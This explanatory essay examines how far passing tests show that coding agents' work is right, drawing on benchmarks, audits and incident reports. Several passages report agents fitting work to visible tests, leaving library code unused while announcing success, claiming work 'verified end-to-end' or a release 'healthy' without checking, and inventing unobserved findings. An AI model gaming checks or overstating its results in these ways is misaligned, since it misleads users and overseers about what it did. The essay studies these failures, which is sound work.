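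The result changes if "right" means that a maintainer would merge the patch. If roughly half of the 275 passes were unacceptable, as METR's figures suggest, then about 38% of the unacceptable patches had passed, and the likelihood ratio is only 2.6. Neither figure is precise, because this comparison mixes different agents and additional tests can't find every fault. But the gap is large enough that the same test results can strongly support "the reported bug is fixed" and only weakly support "this change is ready to merge".

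### From most of the tests to the whole task

METR's agents worked on small changes, for which the human-written fixes averaged about 17 lines. On larger assignments, passing most of the tests is very different from finishing. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gave them 101 development assignments. An agent starts with a short handoff note and has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and reading company records. Hidden tests then grade its work.

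*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour. However, Claude Opus 5.5 completed only seven of the 101 assignments and GPT-6 Astra only eight, where completion meant passing every test. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its share of passing tests rose to nearly 79%, but it still completed eight assignments.

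Opus 5.5 was also too optimistic in its handoff notes. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. If an agent reports eight requirements as done, and each report independently has a 69% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are done is only 5% (0.69<sup>8</sup>). Real errors tend to occur together, so the true figure may be higher, but an agent that is fairly confident about each part should still be much less confident about the whole.

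The study is limited because a language model played the colleagues, and real ones might answer differently. The researchers also analysed the handoff notes of only one model. But a payments benchmark from Stripe produced a similar pattern. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that agents averaged 78.1%, while only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

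### Visible cases and unseen ones

*AgentSWE* measured how well a good score on visible examples predicts performance on other cases. In its creation tasks, where a coding agent builds another agent from scratch, the builder could test its work on two example cases, see the scores and feedback, and revise. Graders then froze the result and ran it on six unseen cases, some of which covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. The eleven runs that finished development with at least 90 points out of 100 averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

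Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes an extreme case. The model Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers questions about databases. It wrote 2,073 lines of code that matched particular phrases from the two examples and ran queries prepared for them. The program scored 96 at the end of development but failed all six unseen runs. In five of them, it stopped almost immediately because it didn't recognise the type of request.

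Qwen3.6 was the weakest model in the study, but stronger ones had the same problem. On the same database task, two later builds by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 on the visible cases and 11 and 6.5 on the unseen ones. In another experiment, the finished agents had two and a half times as long for each case and averaged 70.3 on visible cases and 31.5 on unseen ones, so a lack of time did not explain the gap.

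Part of the gap arises because the unseen cases for the creation tasks were designed to test more of the requirement. The optimisation tasks give a cleaner comparison because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. On these tasks, agents improved an existing program by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. Repeated revision had fitted the programs to the visible cases, much as retrying does in the coupon calculation.

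Visible examples help agents build better software. On a task to build an agent that translates scientific PDFs, builds with no example cases scored zero on unseen cases, while builds with two examples averaged 34.3. Four examples brought no further gain. An agent should use the examples it receives, but after revising its work to fit them, it needs new cases to test how well the work generalises.

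### When right work fails

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, covering problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too.

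OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

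Some tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned. Some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, or pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A separate audit in the forum post *swe bench pro is even worse* found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because their tests required the exact class names the original developers had used.

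The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated detail or reproduced the original code from its training data. Even a pass on a very strict test can therefore be poor evidence that an agent could do similar work in a new project.

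METR's study found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That sample was small and not random. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked specifically at problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

*SWE-Together* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents work with a user over several turns. Its graders score each submission against a list of behaviours the user wanted, rather than relying on tests alone, because different agents may satisfy the same request with quite different code.

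Bayes' rule works the same way for a failure as for a pass, except that the odds are multiplied by P(fail | right) / P(fail | wrong). In the coupon example, the project's tests reject 5% of right work and 50% of wrong work, so a failure divides the odds by ten and lowers the agent's confidence from 70% to 19%. If the tests rejected 30% of right work, a failure would lower it only to 58%.

The better the agent, the more likely it is that a failure comes from a flaw in the test. Suppose an agent gets 95% of a certain kind of task right and uses the original tests, which reject only 5% of right work. After a failure, its work still has a 66% chance of being right, so it should compare the failing test with the user's request before changing the code. For example, an old test might require the checkout page to have exactly one button, and the new "Apply" button would make it fail. The agent could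 make the test pass by removing the button, but then the customer couldn't apply the coupon.

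## Cases in which the checks passed and the product was broken

Documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show how a product can be broken while every check passes, which a likelihood ratio doesn't explain because it only sums up how far to trust a pass. In each case at least one of the five premises was false, and often somebody could have discovered this within minutes.

These cases show that a kind of failure happens and how, but not how common it is, because developers write up striking failures and rarely the times when the tests passed and the software worked. The evidence ranges from a controlled experiment with public files to single reports by developers about their own projects.

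### A data table that worked and a library that didn't

In the best-documented case, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft had Copilot CLI rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The original table uses React and the new one had to use Angular, both of which are frameworks for web pages. Users of the table can sort and select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The task description ruled out "monolithic demos".

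Each of the two models did three runs without access to the 222 browser tests and six with access. In three of those six, the instructions warned the agent to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the other three, the instructions omitted this warning and told the agent to exit once the tests passed and it had covered the task's requirements.

The table gives the number of tests passed in each run. A run counts as "affected" if the demo page handled some of the tested behaviour itself instead of using the library.

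| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222; no run affected | 161, 221, 222; two runs affected |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222; two runs affected | 221, 221, 222; all three runs affected |

The score of 161 comes from a run in which GPT-5.5 could have used the tests but never ran them. It built a library, reviewed it and stopped after about nine minutes.

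### How the researchers found the unused code

The scores can't distinguish a working library from a missing one, so Ma and colleagues also audited the source code. They looked at four table features that have to keep track of state: selection, sorting, column widths and keyboard navigation. For each feature, they checked whether the library implemented it and whether the demo page used that code. A script counted the places where the demo called the library, ignoring type-only imports because they don't run any code. Doubtful matches counted in the agent's favour, so the audit is more likely to miss a real problem than to report a false one.

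The 12 runs with access to the tests had 48 such parts, and 20 of them failed the audit. For 12 of the 20, the library held a complete implementation that the demo page never called. For the other eight, the library either had no implementation or could only draw the controls on the screen.

The researchers confirmed the audit with *no-op ablations*, in which they replaced the body of a library function with code that does nothing and reran the tests for that part. They did this to all 12 unused implementations, and no test results changed. When they did it to three implementations that the demo pages used, tests failed every time, including 15 of the 34 navigation tests in one run and 7 in another.

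The unused code may well work, but none of the 222 tests ran it, so their passes are no evidence about it either way.

The tests checked a web page, but the user had asked for a library, so passing them did not show that the agent had built what the user wanted. The agent could have discovered this with the same ablation, since the full set of tests took only 52 seconds in one run. It could also have written a small separate page that imports the library and sorts a table. In the run that produced a single file and no library, listing the files would have revealed the problem.

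In the runs without access, the agents' unit tests never covered clicking and dragging, which make up much of the table's behaviour. The agents could have tested these by trying the table in a browser, since they had internet access and permission to install anything they needed.

Some of the agents' messages show that their attention shifted to the tests. Early in one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In its final message, it announced a component library and 222 passes, although the library had no code to track selection, sorting or column widths. Ma and colleagues leave open whether such agents knowingly aimed at the tests, as the early plans suggest, or failed to notice what was missing, as the confident final messages suggest.

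### How the two agents differed

In four of six runs with access to the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 built a library that its demo page actually used. It failed to do so in the other two, both of which had the instructions without the warning. GPT-5.5 failed under both sets of instructions and built such a library only in the one run where it ignored the tests.

The warning may have helped Claude, but three runs are too few to tell. If a third of Claude's runs failed regardless of the instructions, three runs in a row would still succeed about 30% of the time.

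All six Claude runs with access to the tests, even the four good ones, left out the file needed to publish the library as a package and had no unit tests written by the agent. Every Claude run without access included that file and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. The runs with access took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without access, and Claude ran the tests between 35 and 114 times in each. The extra work produced a more accurate table, but the package still lacked these files.

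### What eighteen runs can support

The experiment was small, and the comparison between runs with and without access is less clean than it appears. The agents without access produced no demo page that the tests could use, so they had no chance to put the table's behaviour in the wrong place. The researchers later wrote six demo pages for them, designed to call the libraries.

Comparing only what the libraries contained is fairer. All six libraries from runs without access had code for selection, sorting and column widths. Three of the 12 runs with access lacked at least one of these. The audit slightly favored the runs without access, because it passed one library's keyboard navigation even though that library had no code for the arrow keys.

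The added demo pages also made the scores less certain. An early version of one page supplied navigation behaviour that the library lacked, and the run's score fell from 170 to 148 when the researchers removed it. They estimate that the remaining errors affect one to eight behaviours per run. That is too few to close the gap between the best score without access to the tests, which was 189, and the scores of the runs that used them, which were 221 or 222.

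### A report "verified end-to-end"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes the company's tests of the new model. Anthropic took transcripts of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version inside the company, had Claude search them for clear mistakes, and grouped the results.

In one session, a user asked the agent to rebuild a revenue report after some changes to the workflow that produces it. The agent checked the code's types, the connections between the workflow's steps and a simulation of its permissions. These checks passed, but the agent should also have run the workflow. Instead, it told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end" and that "the run should go through". The user ran the report immediately, and it failed.

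The agent's checks were real and they passed, but none of them executed the workflow, so the premise that they tested the changed behaviour was false. Running the workflow once would have shown the problem. The agent had a "verify" skill with written instructions for doing this, but didn't use it.

Anthropic put this session in a group of 16, out of 886, in which Claude reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. That 1.8% isn't the rate at which Claude's completion claims are false, because many of the sessions may have contained no completion claims, and mistakes that surfaced only after a session ended wouldn't appear in its transcript. Claude also classified the sessions and may have missed some mistakes. Anthropic chose the printed examples partly for their severity, so the typical case in the group may be milder.

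A rarer mistake, with three cases in the sample, was inventing details the agent had never observed. One agent was looking for bugs in a feature that stores access keys. It reported that two keys with the same name could be confused, so that one customer's requests might use another customer's key. It had opened a test session to examine this but never ran the check, and the empty session log was enough to prove that.

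### A release called healthy

In another of Anthropic's examples, a user had just switched on a change to a live system and asked the agent to watch for trouble. After about six minutes, the agent reported that the release looked healthy, with "no error signal at all". An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off.

The agent had been searching the logs for one type of error by name and had found none, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under different names. When it investigated the incident, it estimated that between 37,000 and 54,000 requests were affected, but the true figure was about a million. It had missed requests that users abandoned or that ran into a one-hour limit, because those never produced the usual log entry. It also wrongly blamed the incident for an alert that had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live.

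The agent's search was in effect a test with a poor oracle, because it counted only one kind of error and couldn't distinguish a healthy release from one that was failing in another way. Counting all errors by name, or comparing the number of successful requests before and after the change, would have exposed the problem and taken about as long. To check the alert, the agent only had to look at two timestamps, which it did once the user questioned its account.

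This session is one of 41 (4.6% of the sample) in which Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. Not all of them involved false reports of success, so the 4.6% figure is even weaker evidence of how often a passing check misleads an agent.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But in everyday use inside the company, it still often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and exaggerated how complete its work was. Anthropic gave no counts this time, so the two versions can't be compared on these behaviors.

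### 1,297 tests and a missing database column

Individual developers have described similar failures. Outsiders can't check most of the details in these single reports, but the developers explain how the failures happened more fully than a large survey could.

In one such report, a coding agent added the same feature to three similar services in a single session. Each service had to measure how long a call to an outside system took and save the time in a database. All 1,297 tests passed. The developer felt uneasy about the third service, opened the file that defines its database table, and found no column for the time. The service measured the time correctly and attached it to an object in memory, but never saved it to the database.

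The tests never saved the new figure and read it back, so they didn't exercise the changed behaviour. Each test run also created a new database from the current definitions, whereas a real installation already has a database and needs a *migration* (a script that changes an existing database) to add the column. The third service lacked the migration too, so even if the agent had remembered the definition, the tests could have passed while every attempt to save the figure in an existing database failed.

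Saving one measurement through the third service and reading it back from an upgraded database would have revealed both faults, which took three lines to fix. Checking the first two services would not have revealed them, because the agent had completed those services.

### 828 tests and an agent that never received its task

In *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*, Raph describes a larger gap between passing checks and a working product. Raph runs SAM, an open-source platform where users type a task and an AI agent carries it out on a rented server. Coding agents rebuilt SAM's task handling in eight pull requests. The user interface had 828 passing tests, and other parts of the project had more. An automated reviewer examined every pull request and found real faults.

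On February 28, Raph submitted a real task. The system found a server, set up a workspace, registered a session and marked the task as in progress. About half an hour later, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code still waiting for its first message.

The cause was a function named `createAgentSessionOnNode`, which, despite its name, only added a record of the session and didn't start an agent. The feature's whole purpose was to work unattended, but Claude Code started only when someone connected to the server through a browser, and even then someone had to send it the task.

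No code delivered the user's task to the agent, and dividing the project into eight pieces had hidden this gap. The piece that managed the servers relied on the server software to pass on the task. The piece that stored chat messages saved the task for display in the browser and left its delivery to something else. A design document stated that the agent would receive the task, and later work proceeded as if the code already did this. Each piece had good tests, but no test checked whether a user's task reached the agent.

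Raph found the fault by submitting one task and waiting for a reply, but only after all eight pull requests had been merged. Doing this earlier would have shown that the tests missed the changed behaviour. The fix, about 629 lines across 17 files, added a way to start the agent and send it the task.

Raph argues that coding agents make such gaps more likely because they build what a specification describes without checking who will handle a missing step. A single project can't establish this, and human teams also lose steps between components. The account better supports the narrower point that hundreds of tests that stop at the same boundary don't show what happens across it.

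### Green on one machine, red on another

Sometimes a project's own CI catches the error before a user does. *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026) reports on five months of running coding agents on several projects. On one day, two agents each reorganised a file that controls CI, and both reported that the tests passed. Both changes failed in CI within minutes because the agents had renamed a job, and some of the project's tests check the job names in that file. One agent admitted that it had read only the end of the test output.

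More often, Holloran's agents had honestly run the wrong checks. In one batch of seven pull requests, two failed because CI ran a stricter linter command that also checks for duplicated code. In another project, the test tool didn't check types, so the tests passed although a mock had the wrong type, and only the type checker in CI detected the error. In a third case, an import worked during development and in the tests but broke in the production build, which moves files around.

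In one case, all 3,933 tests passed on the agent's machine, but one of them failed twice in CI. The agent's machine had version 24 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while CI used version 26, which the project called for. The failing test involved a cookie that should expire at once. The simulated browser treated a cookie as expired only if its expiry time was earlier than the current time. Version 26 was fast enough to read the cookie within the same millisecond, when the two times were equal, so the cookie was still there.

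In most of these cases, the agent wrongly assumed that its test conditions resembled the conditions that mattered. Reading the CI configuration and running the same commands with the same version of Node would have revealed the failures. A failed check doesn't always mean the product is broken, either. In the cookie example, the odd behaviour was in the simulated browser. A pass can also go out of date without any change to the code. One of Holloran's pull requests passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 because somebody had published a security warning about one of its dependencies in between.

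### A summary that never changes

Columbia's DAPLab found another failure in a journal app's summary button. The AI service that writes the summaries requires a key, which works like a password. The agent made up a placeholder key instead of asking the user for a real one, so the service rejected every request. The app then displayed a fixed sentence that began "Today was a good day…", which someone glancing at the screen could mistake for a real summary.

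DAPLab doesn't report which automated checks this app passed. But a test that only checked whether the summary box was filled would pass with any text in it. Entering a happy day and a miserable one would expose the fault, since both would get the same summary.

### A compiler with a 99% pass rate

Software can pass a very large number of tests and still have basic faults. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites Carlini tried, and it could build Linux and Doom.

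Carlini listed several of the compiler's limitations and warned that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Other people then tested it on randomly generated programs. It silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another.

To find the causes, Regehr, a computer scientist whose research group wrote both generators, collected programs that the compiler mistranslated, cut each one down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix the underlying bug (Regehr, 2026). Several bugs came from the compiler mixing up numbers that can be negative with numbers that can't, so a large positive number could turn negative. Regehr considers these basic mistakes that a serious compiler wouldn't contain. The standard tests hadn't covered enough different inputs to reveal them.

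After 11 repairs, Regehr ran about 200,000 new random programs overnight with each generator and found no further mistranslations. By the 3/*n* rule, 200,000 clean tests put the failure rate below about 0.0015%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the kinds of program each generator writes, and Regehr expects that more bugs remain outside that range.

Random testing took little effort here because the program generators already existed and testers had a way to tell whether the output was right. One generator predicts what each of its programs should print. For programs from the other, testers can compare the output with the results from an established compiler. Most projects have neither a ready-made generator nor a way to check the output of random tests.

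### A bug that also passed the end-to-end tests

A bug in Claude Code got past almost every kind of check. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation. On March 26, the company released a change to make Claude Code respond faster when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, it deleted it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

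According to Anthropic, the change contained a bug but had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by the company's staff. An unrelated change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to track the bug down.

The checks evidently didn't cover a session that sat idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. A test with a simulated clock could cover this case in seconds, but somebody has to think of writing it. Many of the checks suggested above look more obvious in hindsight than they were. An agent that has just finished its work doesn't know that it should search for a second error name or install a different version of Node. But it doesn't need hindsight to run the revenue report, submit a task to SAM or import the table library, because these are the first things a user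 would do.

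## Tests that the agent writes for itself

When a project has no suitable tests, a coding agent often writes its own, as the six agents without browser tests did in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Self-written tests are weaker evidence than tests from another source, because the same misunderstanding can shape both the code and the expected results.

### A test that cannot fail

In the extreme case, a test takes its expected value from the code it is supposed to check. Suppose the web shop calculates discounts itself, in a function called `apply_coupon`, and the agent writes this test for the checkout total:

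```python
def test_coupon_total():
    expected = apply_coupon(80, "SAVE10")
    assert checkout_total(80, "SAVE10") == expected
```

A test that checks the result of `checkout_total` against `apply_coupon` compares a number with itself, because `checkout_total` gets its answer by calling `apply_coupon`. An $80 order should cost $72 with the coupon. If `apply_coupon` wrongly subtracts a flat $5, both sides equal $75 and the test passes. Typing 72 as the expected value would expose the fault.

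The tianpan.co blog post *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* uses the term "assertion laundering" for an agent writing tests that only confirm what the code currently does. It argues that this happens because agents start from the code and work out its behavior before writing the test. These tests look like any others and raise the coverage figure.

Typing the number doesn't help an agent that has misread the coupon as $10 off, because it would type 70.

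### Separately written programs fail together

Having someone else write the tests removes some shared errors, but not all. Evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program from one specification and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the method to 1978 and notes that its cost long limited it mostly to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, so people are experimenting with the method again. Some early supporters also wanted to use a second version as a test oracle, by running both on many inputs and treating matching outputs as proof that they were correct.

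Both uses assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

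Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked the angle between the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when they lie on a line, and more than one forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

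The experiment used students and one fairly small program, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. The researchers concluded that extra versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. The result matters for tests because working out an expected value is, in effect, writing a second version of the program for one input. A separate author may repeat the original mistake, and there is less separation between an agent's code and its own tests than there was between the students' programs.

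### Tests that pass when the code does nothing

A test can be weak even when its author understands the task. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) included 90 tasks in which agents wrote tests for existing, working code. The graders ran each agent's tests on that code, then replaced the relevant part with a stub that did nothing useful and ran them again. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second. This is a crude form of mutation testing, because the planted fault is as large as possible.

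In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that handles incoming mail. It chose to test messages that the program had already seen, which the function should leave alone, so the test expected a result of 0, no further calls and two messages still in the mailbox. The graders replaced the function's whole body with `return 0`, and the test passed because this stub also met all three expectations. The reference solution instead tested cases where the function has a visible effect, such as deleting messages, which should reduce the mailbox from three messages to one.

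Raghavendra and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly when they examined the top models' failures. The agents' tests covered many cases but checked too little in each. They checked what a function should do, but rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in Codex, succeeded in 44.36% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code succeeded in 38.51%. Besides passing the stub check, an attempt had to include tests for every behaviour on a list written by experts, and the models failed this second requirement more often. So the 56% of GPT-5.4's attempts that failed did not all produce tests that a stub could pass.

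### Accepting correct work and rejecting incorrect work

The stub check shows whether tests fail when code is missing. An agent also needs tests that distinguish a correct change from a plausible but incorrect one. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' tests do this on 619 tasks in ten programming languages. The researchers collected 82,579 patches from coding agents' earlier runs and used each task's official tests to label 27,749 of them correct and 54,830 incorrect. Agents then wrote tests for each task, and the researchers ran those tests on the patches.

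| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

The last column is a very strict measure because a single wrong verdict failed the task, and a typical task had about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. The tests also had to fail on the original faulty code and pass on the developers' own fix. Programmers often judge a new test by that requirement alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met it on 59.29% of tasks, but got every verdict right on only 9.21%. Lu and colleagues had removed tasks that were easy for most models, so the percentages would probably be higher on ordinary work.

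The other two columns give a rough likelihood ratio, which is about 4.4 (0.502 / 0.114) for GPT-5.6 Sol's tests. A pass would therefore raise an agent's confidence from 70% to about 91%. A failure would lower it only to about 57%, because these tests reject half of all correct patches. An agent that trusts such a failure may waste time changing correct code.

Even a ratio of 4.4 probably overstates what a pass shows about an agent's own code. The patches came from separate runs of many different models, so an incorrect patch and the test often rested on different misreadings. When the same agent writes both, they are more likely to share the same misreading.

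Some of the verdicts counted as wrong are also debatable. One task concerned a web server's setting for several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored. Its test also required an error when the setting was empty, though the official tests don't require one. The task description mentioned neither point, so the agent had to guess.

### Twenty requests in a row

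In everyday use, an undetected mistake becomes part of the code that the agent builds on next. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured this effect with BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model wrote each request's specification from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point, and the agent never sees those tests.

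For each request, the agent starts a new conversation with the specification and the code left by the previous request. It submits when it believes it has finished. A grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones without showing the agent the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. A *silent miss* is a submission that the agent believes is complete but that fails its hidden tests.

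A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Ten models tried each chain eight times and completed 51% on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. When they received the requests one at a time, they completed about 95%.

Much of this drop comes from small failure rates compounding. If each request has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 36% (0.95<sup>20</sup>), close to the 39% of attempts in which the agents got through a whole chain without a failure. But a developer who noticed a failure would normally fix it before moving on, and the agents seldom did. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that began to fail ever passed again.

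The misses also made later work harder. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as requests that started from clean code. The requests after a miss might have been more difficult anyway, so Cuadron and Gupta had three models try the same requests starting from the developers' code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the time on its own broken code and 5.6% on the developers' code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% of the time on its own code and 13.5% on the developers'. The difference for Claude Fable 5 was smaller, 21.8% against 13.1%, and could be due to chance.

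The agents' code was a good base for further work as long as it was correct. When their code for all the earlier requests had passed the hidden tests, agents building on it succeeded only about one percentage point less often than agents building on the developers' code. No model did more than four points worse.

In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure broke something that had previously worked. In one chain, GPT-5.6 Sol added three decorators (labels that a programmer puts above a function) to a library for command-line programs. Each could turn a function into a command on its own. The next request asked for the three to work together. The agent no longer had the earlier conversation, so it looked through the project's history and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then changed two of the decorators so that they no longer worked alone.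 All the application tests it ran passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed.

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of its projects are small. It also measures correctness with a fixed set of tests, so it can't show whether a user would have been satisfied. Some of those tests are questionable. When language models investigated the 4,787 failures from the agents' first attempts, they attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

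### How little a passing run changed

Cuadron and Gupta also looked at what the agents had done before each of 55,487 submissions. The agents ran tests before 97% of them. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the submissions that failed, 59% followed a passing run.

These figures imply that submissions without a passing run failed about 9% of the time. They also imply that the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1.04, so a pass gave the agent almost no evidence that its submission was right.

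Running the tests may still have affected the code. The comparison covers finished work, and by then the agent had usually fixed the mistakes its tests could detect, so those that remained were mostly ones the tests could not detect. The runs included the projects' existing tests as well as the agents' own. In a smaller sample from an earlier version of the experiment, 184 misses ended with a passing run and a claim of success, and half of those runs used the project's test suite.

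In at least 43 of the 300 misses in that sample, the agent had a warning. It had run a test that later counted against its submission, and the last recorded result from its own runs of that test was a failure.

In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone. The developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites, depending on the model. Like the results from *SWEPatchTest*, this suggests that agents often write tests that require behavior nobody asked for.

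### Asking another agent to review the work

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether review by a second agent, which didn't write the code, would solve the problem. They collected 109 incorrect implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewers could write and run tests, and they accepted or rejected each implementation.

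Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect work. The other three, all GPT models, accepted 40% to 55% of it, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged both members correctly in only 19% of pairs.

This was a hard test because the incorrect items were mistakes an agent had already missed. Different instructions might also make the reviewers more careful. But with the information the reviewers had here, a second agent's approval was weak evidence.

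The three strict reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own incorrect implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. They also rejected their own correct implementations less often, so the difference wasn't only that they missed their own mistakes. A likely explanation is that each model tends to interpret a specification the same way every time and approves code that fits this interpretation.

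Different models also failed on the same requests, much as Knight and Leveson's students failed on the same inputs. On the first attempt, 44 of the 280 chains were not completed by any of the ten models. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been 0.2. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with an expected 5%. Unfair hidden tests may explain part of this overlap, since they would affect every model.

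### One message from outside

The agents could fix some of their mistakes once they knew that something was wrong. In another experiment, an agent whose code failed the hidden tests received a message saying only that external verification had failed, and got one chance to repair the work before the next request. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Individual models gained 1 to 22 percentage points, though for three of the ten the gain could have been due to chance.

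The improvement came from the information in the message rather than from the extra attempt. When Cuadron and Gupta restarted agents on the same broken code in a new conversation without the message, the agents did no better on the next request. After a successful repair, agents failed the next request about as rarely as they did on code that had been correct from the start.

More detailed messages led to more repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 fixed the mistake in about 30% of cases after the bare message, and in about 46% when the failing tests were named. Repeating the bare message after each failed repair took about three rounds to reach the same rate, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds.

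The repairs raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the agent had to repair code without the conversation in which it had written it. When the researchers tested the effect of false alarms by rejecting correct submissions at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the code working. Two models lost at most two points of chain completion with one false alarm for every ten correct submissions, but they lost most of the benefit with one for every two.

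These messages came from hidden tests, which ordinary users don't have. But a user who tries the new feature and sees it fail can send much the same message, and can usually add what happened.

### What self-written tests are good for

A test based on a wrong understanding of the task can still catch code that doesn't do what the agent intended, such as a misspelt name, a crash on an empty cart or a discount that the code adds instead of subtracting. In BOBA-Bench's smaller sample, the agents saw a failing test while working on 62% of the requests that they completed correctly. Some of those tests were already failing before the agent started, but other failures probably led to useful corrections.

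Saved tests can also protect working code from later changes. If GPT-5.6 Sol had kept a test for a decorator used alone, that test would have failed at the next request. Cuadron and Gupta measured a similar benefit from the developers' tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 completed the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often when the tests for earlier requests were visible in the project. Part of the gain came from names and conventions that the tests revealed, which an agent's own tests wouldn't supply.

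It is harder to say how much self-written tests raise success rates, because neither BOBA-Bench nor *SWEPatchTest* compared the same agent on the same tasks with and without such tests.

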